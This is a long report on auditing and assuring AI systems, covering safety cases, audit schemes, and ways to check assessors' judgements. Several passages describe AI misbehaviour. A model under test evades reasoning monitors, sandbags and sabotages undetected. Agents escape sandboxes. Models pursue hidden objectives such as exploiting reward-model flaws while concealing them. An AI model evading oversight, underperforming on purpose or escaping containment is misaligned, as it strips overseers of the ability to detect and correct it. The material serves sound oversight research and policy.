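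At the distributor, an annual review could examine who is allowed to change the agent, and the new payment access would trigger a review in June. The automated check detects a change that the finance manager didn't report.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives a similar order, with conclusions about models going out of date fastest and conclusions about governance slowest. It puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would occur between annual audits. But governance can also change quickly, as it did at the chemical site where Le Coze and Dupré found changes that the audits had missed.

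Automated checks also miss changes in things that nobody thought to record. Suppliers might gradually start sending longer emails in other languages, without any change to the agent's configuration. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a remedy for a narrower problem, in which AI agents stop using words in the same way. The system tests each certified term at set intervals on a fresh sample of recent events, and revokes the certificate if the upper bound on the rate of disagreement is too high. The distributor could likewise have someone check a random sample of last month's emails, even if nothing seems to have changed.

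### Indicators that can refute a claim

A company can also keep its safety case up to date with evidence from the system in use, which makes it a dynamic safety case. One way is to use safety performance indicators, which are compulsory under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim is in doubt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of tasks completed, is not linked to a claim in this way.

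Suppose the AI company with the coding agent improves its review procedure and can again claim that its monitor and reviewers miss at most 1% of harmful changes. Each month, security staff plant 100 new, well-disguised harmful changes, and the company treats more than three misses as a breach. If the true miss rate is 1%, a false alarm will occur in about one month in 54. If the rate has risen to 5%, the test has a 74% chance of detecting the increase each month. But if the rate has only doubled to 2%, the chance is 14% a month, and the company will take about seven months on average to notice. It could detect the increase sooner by planting more changes, but this would take more of the reviewers' time.

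This is a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before harm occurs. A count of harmful changes that reached the live systems would be a lagging indicator. Leveson suggests finding leading indicators by listing the assumptions on which safety depends, then watching for signs that those assumptions are failing.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a breach counts directly against a claim, while a long run of good results normally supports it only indirectly, through periodic expert reviews. If the company expresses its confidence as a number, it can raise the number after good results and lower it after bad ones.

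Few people have worked out how to do this for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them on AI safety cases, and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring of the system in use and to decisions about what to do next. The researchers collected the studies in August 2025, so later work may have done better.

### Approving changes in advance

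The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes before making them. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes its planned changes to a device's AI software, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, although other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

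For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays could plan to retrain it for two more types of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. The regulator would approve the test and the pass mark before anyone knew the result, which would make it harder for the company to choose a test that favours the new version afterwards.

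Advance approval works for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA said in its draft guidance for medical devices in general that a plan should contain only "a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can test. The distributor's assessor could have approved payment access in March on the condition that the agent passed certain tests first. But an AI developer can't list everything that its next general-purpose model will be able to do, so it could not get meaningful advance approval for that model.

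### Staged release and near misses

A developer can release a system to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. If there are no serious failures in the first 100,000 sessions, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. There could still be around 30 failures in a next stage of a million sessions, but only about six in a stage of 200,000. Smaller steps therefore limit how much harm can occur before the developer notices a problem.

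The calculation assumes that later users will behave like the first ones. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These customers may be more careful than the general public and are less likely to be criminals. A short first stage will also usually miss very rare failures and harms that emerge slowly, such as a hidden software flaw that nobody exploits for a year.

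Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, provide more evidence. If the distributor's clerk catches nine out of ten wrong payments, there will be nine near misses for every loss, and the company will probably learn of the problem before it loses any money. Barrett and colleagues recommend using near misses to update the list of hazards and the estimate of remaining risk. But staff have to recognise and report near misses, and a fall in reports may only mean that staff have stopped reporting them. If no safeguard can stop a failure from causing harm, there will also be no near misses to report.

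Sometimes the first sign of a problem is the harm itself. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code. As Barrett and colleagues recount, the code sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. An annual review would not have helped, and even a review triggered by the first losses would have had to finish in well under an hour. For failures this fast, a company needs limits that stop the system automatically.

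### Monitors that weaken

Many safety arguments for AI agents depend on monitoring their live use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

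The findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but not how often it would try. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

OpenAI's research had been more reassuring six months earlier, in March. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reports that the company gave 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The models failed badly, which suggested that monitoring was still viable. The trade publication Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% on this kind of control and Astra scored 60.9%. The March result may have been correct about the 13 models, but any safety case based on it would have had to be reopened in September. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had already called this form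 of monitoring "fragile" in a paper they co-wrote in 2025.

A weaker monitor also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of such cases and flags eight for the old model, which implies ten cases in total. Four flags for the new model would imply five cases if the monitor still catches 80%, but ten, the same as before, if it now catches only 40%. The drop in flags alone therefore doesn't establish that Astra behaves better, although OpenAI's other tests also found better behaviour, which makes a real improvement more likely.

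A developer should therefore test its monitor on each new model, using deliberate misbehaviour like the coding agent's disguised changes. An assessor who relies on the monitor can make the conclusion valid only while the monitor catches a minimum share of this misbehaviour. If the share falls below that minimum on a new model, the conclusion lapses, even if the monitor has raised no alerts.

Later models may make this kind of monitoring harder still. Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal processing before it produces each word. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. However, several experts told Fortune (2026) they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI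 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it wants to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, but also needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on that reasoning.

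## What do AI audit schemes ask auditors to examine?

An assessor who works under a law or a public pledge usually has to answer the question it sets. An auditor at the insecticide plant could have reached any of four conclusions about the gas detectors:

- The plant has detectors.
- Staff follow the procedure for them, such as testing each one every month.
- The detectors work, meaning that they would warn workers in time.
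- The remaining risk is acceptable, so the plant can keep running.

The auditor in 2007 could confirm that the plant had detectors just by looking. To check the procedure, the auditor would have had to sample the test records. To find out whether the detectors worked, the auditor would have had to set one off, see who heard the alarm, and have a rule for the maximum acceptable delay. Calling the remaining risk acceptable requires a limit on the chance of a death. An auditor can apply such a limit but has no special authority to set it.

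The same four conclusions are possible for AI. Suppose a company's monitor scans its agents' sessions for attempts to break out of a sandbox. The records show that it scanned every session, so staff followed the procedure. Security staff then stage 200 break-out attempts, and the monitor misses 50. An auditor could not have learned this from the scanning records. Whether a 25% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often agents try to escape and what they could reach if they succeeded.

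| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Conclusion required |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether an AI company's controls "are operating as intended" | Staff follow the controls, and perhaps that the controls work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether an AI developer complies with its own safety framework | The developer follows its framework |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Whether the company manages large-scale risks adequately | The company's risk management works |
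| New York City's Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race | None: the auditor reports the figures |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Whether a large online platform met its legal duties, including effective measures against risk | The platform followed the law and its measures work |

Under none of these schemes does the outside auditor have to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

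### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review points out that the accord creates no legal duty, no penalties and no role for a supervising agency.

In the White House AI accord, companies commit to four layers of control, according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess the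 controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

The company promises that its models will not hack anyone by accident, but the auditor judges the controls by what the company intended them to do. If one company designs its monitor to catch half of all break-outs and another designs one to catch 95%, both monitors can work as intended. A reader who saw only the auditors' conclusions could not tell the two companies apart.

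An auditor at OpenAI on 7 July 2026 would have had to report a problem with the sandbox, because OpenAI intended it to keep agents off the internet and agents had already escaped it. The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring would have been harder to criticise, because OpenAI had not planned to use it on those tests, so the monitoring could not have failed to operate as intended.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each lab's technology "will work as intended". His claim goes further than the auditor's conclusion, which concerns the controls. Accountants have struggled for decades with the same "expectation gap" between what people think an audit covers and what it does cover.

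### How the accord compares with financial control

The four layers are modelled closely on how large companies control their accounts. The National Law Review calls this a familiar arrangement, in which managers run the controls, staff and then outsiders test them, and the board oversees the process.

| | A company listed in the US | An AI company under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts | Monitoring and limits on what models can do |
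| Internal check | Usually an internal audit department | An internal team |
| Outside check | A registered audit firm | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses |
| Board | A committee of independent directors that appoints the auditor | An independent committee that receives the reports |
| Definition of a serious failure | A material weakness | None yet |
| Published result | The auditor's opinion | None required |

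Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US-listed companies have had to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting into the accounts. If the auditor finds one, it must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts contain no error.

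Suppose the machine-parts distributor were listed in New York. Its clerks matched every invoice last year, but anyone in the office could add a supplier to the payment system. Although nobody abused this access, the auditor would have to consider how large a fraud it made possible, and might well report a material weakness. This part of a financial audit is the closest to what people want from AI assurance, because it concerns errors that have not happened yet.

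Auditors can make that judgement because they know how large an error must be to matter. They and the managers also normally judge controls using the same published framework, which has five components: the control environment (including who is responsible for what), risk assessment, control activities such as matching invoices, information and communication, and monitoring. The framework's publisher, COSO (2026), has adapted all five to generative AI. Its guidance sorts uses of AI into eight types, such as posting transactions and making judgements, and gives minimum controls for each.

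The distributor could use this guidance for its email agent. It would be less helpful to a frontier developer, because the developer would still have to decide what probability of its models attacking another company would make its controls materially weak.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method, though they have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. At a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

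A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to help the company write better standards, but would then have to judge controls against standards it had helped write.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic. It argues that independent auditors may find flaws in a company's processes before anyone is harmed, and that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

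That would work best against a company that never hires an auditor. It would be much harder to use against a company whose auditor truthfully reports that its weak controls operate as intended.

The accord allows these steps to become law "over time". Trump has also set up a government task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He announced the task force on 4 October, so the report should be ready in early February 2027.

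### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, which makes it harder for managers to hide an unwelcome finding. They normally leave managers to fix problems, because otherwise they would later have to audit their own work. The accord's internal team must check the controls and also ensure that the company fixes any problems. If team members make the fixes themselves, the company will need someone else to check those fixes.

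*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares audits of an AI company's models, the systems around them and its governance. Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Auditing governance, for example by checking whether the safety committee has the power to stop a release, costs less and causes less delay. A company that chose by cost alone would therefore audit its governance and learn little about its models.

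The paper finds that a combined audit gives the most durable assurance but costs the most. Suppose a model learns to write effective malware. In a combined audit, the auditor could check whether the company's tests would reveal that ability, whether the result would reach someone able to stop the release, and whether access controls would keep the model away from other staff in the meantime. If the company audits each of these separately, nobody may notice that the test report goes to a committee that meets only once a quarter.

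A company can hire its own auditors, bring in an outside firm or combine the two. Staff auditors can see more without confidential information leaving the company, but outside auditors are more independent. The paper favours a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in specialists when needed. The company could let those specialists read its most sensitive material in a secure room, or give them access only for a limited time.

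This proposal is partly meant to help companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their duties under its AI Act. The code includes a chapter on systemic risk, which here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Under commitment 8 of the code, each company must make someone responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risk. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results. The company can use its own staff or outsiders for this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes the task as providing assurance that these processes are adequate, which requires more than showing that they exist.

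Under commitment 4, companies also have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead with a model, using criteria they choose themselves. An assessor could therefore confirm that a company has an excellent process for checking models against its risk limit, even if outsiders would consider that limit far too high.

The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the models. It makes exceptions, for example, when a model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

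### Compliance with a company's own framework

Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors will check whether an AI developer follows its published safety framework. For example, a framework might promise to test every model's hacking ability before release, hold back any model that scores above 60%, and train all staff to report incidents. An auditor might then find that the company tested every model, released none that scored above 60%, and trained 97% of its staff.

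The company has broken only its promise about training. But the auditor has not considered whether the test measures hacking ability well, or why the limit is 60% rather than 30%. The first two promises also do not apply to models the company never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A count of broken promises can also mislead. A company that keeps 49 out of 50 promises has a compliance rate of 98%, even if the one it broke was to keep its most dangerous model off the internet. Financial auditors would ask whether the breach was material. An auditor of a safety framework needs a similar rule for judging materiality, and the company should not write it alone.

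Compliance reviews are still useful because customers and governments cannot see whether a company runs the tests it promises, and an auditor can usually answer that with a clear yes or no. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about compliance with safety frameworks.

The greater danger is that companies will respond by promising less. If an auditor will check every sentence in the framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "we will test" with "we may test". Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that an assessment done only to satisfy the law can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. He and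 his colleagues concluded that in such cases organisations are more likely to do the minimum.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, worries more about companies that run tests mainly to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A company that is legally required to follow its own framework can comply by weakening the framework, unless the law also sets minimum tests and limits.

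Some assessments that developers already commission go beyond compliance. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes several kinds. Assessors can rerun a developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. They can review whether a test measures what it is supposed to, for example whether a hacking exercise tests real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. They can also use their own methods, or trace the developer's reasoning from the test results to its decision to release the model.

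In the Illinois example, an assessor who reviewed the hacking test could find that it was too easy or too narrow, and one who followed the reasoning could question the 60% limit. But the Forum describes only what its members do or are considering, and developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. Sometimes developers hire outsiders only for extra expertise or staff, and these outsiders can improve the tests without independently checking the company's claims.

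### California decides who may audit

In autumn 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators. AB 1405 creates a public registry of evaluators.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they were to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems must have evaluators embedded in the company, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. California had therefore begun to regulate auditors before deciding what they must do. The accord's signatories had similarly agreed to hire auditors before writing their standards.

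There are practical reasons for this order. A state can remove a dishonest auditor from a registry without settling how to measure a model's hacking ability, and experienced evaluators can help write the standards. Until the standards are written, buyers may read too much into a registered evaluator's report, because a competent evaluator may have examined only a small part of the system.

It will also be hard to record in one register who is qualified for which work. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that evaluating AI models properly can take experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and they also want auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies. A security specialist who is excellent at testing a sandbox might not be able to tell whether a chatbot is harming lonely teenagers.

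Congress is considering national testing requirements in a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It has some support in both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte backs it, and Democrat Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote in autumn 2026. Some of the congressional proposals that the Cato Institute gives as examples would, like the accord, have independent verifiers audit companies' own measures against risk.

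### Hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use software to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Suppose an employer's software considered 100 men and 100 women for warehouse jobs last year, and selected 40 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The auditor divides the women's selection rate (30%) by the men's (40%) to get an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

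In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software under this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio is also less precise than it seems. With 100 men and 100 women, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the software might be strongly biased against women or slightly biased against men. The city's rules require the rates and the ratio but not a margin of error.

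The auditor normally uses data from past applicants. If there is too little of it, the auditor may use test data and must explain why. An employer that has never used the software may rely on an audit based on other employers' data. In that case, the impact ratio describes applicants who may differ from the employer's own, and the software may have changed since. The ratio also does not show whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

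Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted audit results, and 13 had posted the notice that applicants are supposed to see. Employers have wide discretion to decide that their software falls outside the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has no software that it covers.

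Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them and leave those results unpublished. A researcher would need results from a random sample of employers to distinguish between these explanations.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also relied heavily on complaints, but applicants often cannot know that software rejected them.

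The impact ratio calculation was one of the law's strengths, because the method is well known and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. The problems lay in who had to commission an audit, what data the auditor could use and what happened after a bad result. An AI safety law with a much better test could have the same problems.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

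Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the platform met its duties. These include assessing systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children's health, and taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

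If auditors took the word "effective" seriously, they would have to find out whether the measures worked. Suppose a platform changes its recommendations so that teenagers see fewer videos about extreme dieting, and views fall from 10 million to 6 million a month. The auditor can check those numbers, but views may have fallen partly because the videos went out of fashion, and the drop may or may not mean less illness. The law also doesn't set how far views must fall for the measure to count as effective.

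It is much easier to check whether the platform held meetings about the risk, wrote an assessment and assigned someone to deal with it. Brown found that the audit firms did better at this.

Auditors reach a conclusion on each duty and must then give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that publishes incomplete information about its advertisements could therefore get the same overall result as one that ignores a serious danger to children. Readers have to look at the separate conclusions to see the difference.

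The law also allows auditors to leave a question unanswered if they explain why. In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The German judge Daniel Holznagel criticised this practice in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025). Regulators tend to investigate where they suspect trouble, so readers got no answer on some of the duties where they most needed one, although an auditor may reasonably hesitate to prejudge a legal case.

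These audits gave the public and the Commission much more detail about platforms' procedures than they had before, but auditors lacked agreed criteria and so found it hard to judge whether the measures worked.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a frontier AI company. Two auditors can give the same conclusion after very different amounts of work: one may have read the company's report, while the other may have spent months inside the company with access to its computers.

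AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust from the company and looks more at risks across the whole organisation.

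At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even fewer of the company's statements for granted and examine all its relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is feasible yet, and want companies and governments to fund pilot audits and research into better methods.

Deception is difficult to rule out because the auditor has to know about everything the company could be hiding. Financial auditors face the same problem on a much smaller scale when an invoice never reaches the ledger. Suppose a company can account for 92,000 of its 100,000 AI chips. The other 8,000 may be broken, idle or training an undisclosed model. To find out, the auditor might compare electricity bills with computing records and interview the staff who run the machines. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may need to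 see records of how a company allocates its computing power, as well as model internals, training processes and governance records.

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information, so the proposal includes ways to limit access, such as letting only part of the audit team see a secret on the company's premises. AI software might also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. But an audit meant to rule out deception can't easily rely on such a summary unless the auditor can check the software too.

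The levels resemble limited and reasonable assurance, but a higher AAL means both stronger evidence and a wider examination, which financial auditors keep separate. If an auditor spent a year studying one model in depth without looking at the rest of the company, a single number would not show that the work was thorough but narrow. The audit report should state the scope next to the level, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

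An AAL also does not measure how safe a company is. An auditor with complete access could establish beyond serious doubt that a company has described its safeguards honestly and that they are poor. For each type of risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Best practice is a weak standard in a new industry. If no company can yet prevent its agents from escaping, an auditor could truthfully report that a company matches its best competitors and still have no grounds for calling the remaining risk acceptable.

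## How can an assessor's judgement about the future be checked?

Inspectors can check the distributor's audit years later, because the working papers record which 59 invoices the auditor drew and what the auditor found. If the accounts turn out to be wrong, the company can restate them, and everyone can see the size of the error. An assessor who judges an AI system's future behaviour also leaves a file, but it shows only how carefully the assessor worked. Inspectors can check the judgement itself only against events that may be decades away or may never happen.

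In the United States, the PCAOB reviews a selection of completed audits each year and reports how often auditors signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. According to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), inspectors found this deficiency in 23% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8%.

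A deficient audit may still have reached the right opinion, because a company's accounts can be correct even if the auditor gathered too little evidence. The deficiency rate also doesn't represent all audits. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes that the PCAOB selects audits largely for their risk and only some at random.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the big firms improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that a fall this large would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. He suspects that the PCAOB's board, or possibly the Securities and Exchange Commission, removed deficiencies that the inspectors had proposed to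 report, though he accepts that this is speculative. The Commission had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget, and firms can contest draft findings in private.

The rate fell even further, from 52% to 18%, at US firms that audit more than 100 companies but are outside the global networks. These firms have much less political influence than the big four, so favouritism towards the largest firms can't be the whole explanation. The inspectors' draft reports would help settle the question, but they are confidential by law. Kramer suggests that clients should ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

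### Ten quiet years

A forecast of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check than an audit file. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 20. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The first assessor would have given this outcome a 99% chance and the second 60%, so it favours the first by odds of only 1.65 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would now be 62% sure that the first was right.

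A warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If the developer adds safeguards in response to the second assessor's report and ten years pass without an incident, that assessor will look like an alarmist.

Assessors therefore need feedback from something other than catastrophes. One source is a test in which somebody already knows the answer.

### Searching for planted faults

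In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had acquired a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly.

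Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

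The experiment supports giving assessors deep access, although only one team worked without it. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high success rate, since three teams that each had only a 37% chance of success would all succeed about one time in 20. The teams could also search the training data for the documents written to create the fault, whereas a fault that nobody intended may have no such documents.

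*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a particular country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts.

Success in finding the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. It was easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess to it. An assessor's score on planted faults therefore depends partly on how the faults were planted. Nobody knows which method of planting, if any, produces faults that resemble natural ones.

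Suppose a test team plants ten faults in the hospital's discharge-letter system. The assessor finds eight of them, plus four natural faults that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were five natural faults and one remains. But if the assessor finds only one natural fault in five, there were 20 and 16 remain. Nobody can tell from the assessor's 80% success rate on planted faults which estimate is closer to the truth.

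Assessors in such an exercise also expect to find something and may keep looking until they do, whereas in ordinary work they have to decide when to stop. The exercise should therefore include some systems without planted faults. Otherwise, an assessor who reported a hidden objective in every model would get a perfect score.

A more realistic test would use natural faults that a developer has found but not yet announced. The assessor would get the model as it was before the discovery. Somebody still managed to find these faults, so the test could exaggerate how well the assessor would do on faults that nobody has found.

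### Scoring forecasts

Assessors can also forecast events that will happen or not within months, such as whether a new model will lie about its use of tools more often than the old one. The Brier score measures how accurate such forecasts are. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for one forecast is

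(p − o)²

The forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores for each forecast, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. If the forecaster states a probability p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

Suppose ten unrelated AI systems each have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident this year. One assessor correctly forecasts 5% for each system, and another forecasts 1%.

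| Systems that cause an incident | Score of the assessor who said 5% | Score of the assessor who said 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| One | 0.0925 | 0.0981 |

There is a 60% chance that none of the ten systems causes an incident, in which case the assessor who underestimated the risk gets the better score. With 100 systems, that assessor has a 12% chance of scoring better. If the true risk and the forecasts were 100 times lower, it would take about 10,000 systems to bring the chance down to 12%.

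The systems also have to be unrelated. Ten forecasts about the same model may all fail because of one surprise, so they provide less evidence than forecasts about ten unrelated models. Assessors should register every forecast in advance, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, because otherwise they could publish only the accurate ones.

A scoring scheme will mostly reward assessors for predicting common problems, since those occur often enough to score. Poor predictions of common problems are a good reason to doubt an assessor's predictions of rarer ones, but an assessor who predicts common problems well may still have no special insight into catastrophes.

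### A second team

In a replication, a second team repeats the assessment without seeing the first team's result. If the second team knew the first estimate was 1 in 1,000, it would probably produce a similar one and look for mistakes mainly when its own answer differed.

If a second team reruns the first team's tests, it can catch calculation errors and runs that the first team left out. If it chooses its own tests, it can also show how far the conclusion depends on the choice of method. The second kind of replication costs more, but it is more useful for judging future risk, where assessors have no agreed method.

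Two teams of assessors can agree on most systems largely by chance. Suppose each team assesses the same 100 systems and passes 90 of them. If they chose which systems to pass at random, they would agree on about 82 (100 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)). If they agree on 86, each team failed ten systems but only three of those were the same. Disagreement is easier to learn from, because the teams can trace it to a particular test or assumption.

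More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in autumn 2026 suggesting that AI companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This would make replication easier. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For a blind replication, the first team would have to wait to share its results until the second team had finished.

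### Verifiers and credit rating agencies

Planted faults, scores and second teams can show whether assessors can find problems, but assessors must also be willing to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be cautious if they want AI companies to give them access again.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks this would undermine a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. Under the proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license independent organisations as verifiers. A verifier that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence. Developers could choose to be certified by a verifier in return for some protection from lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this arrangement would "insulate the facts" about safety from political decisions. Supporters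 also expect verifiers to compete to develop better tests.

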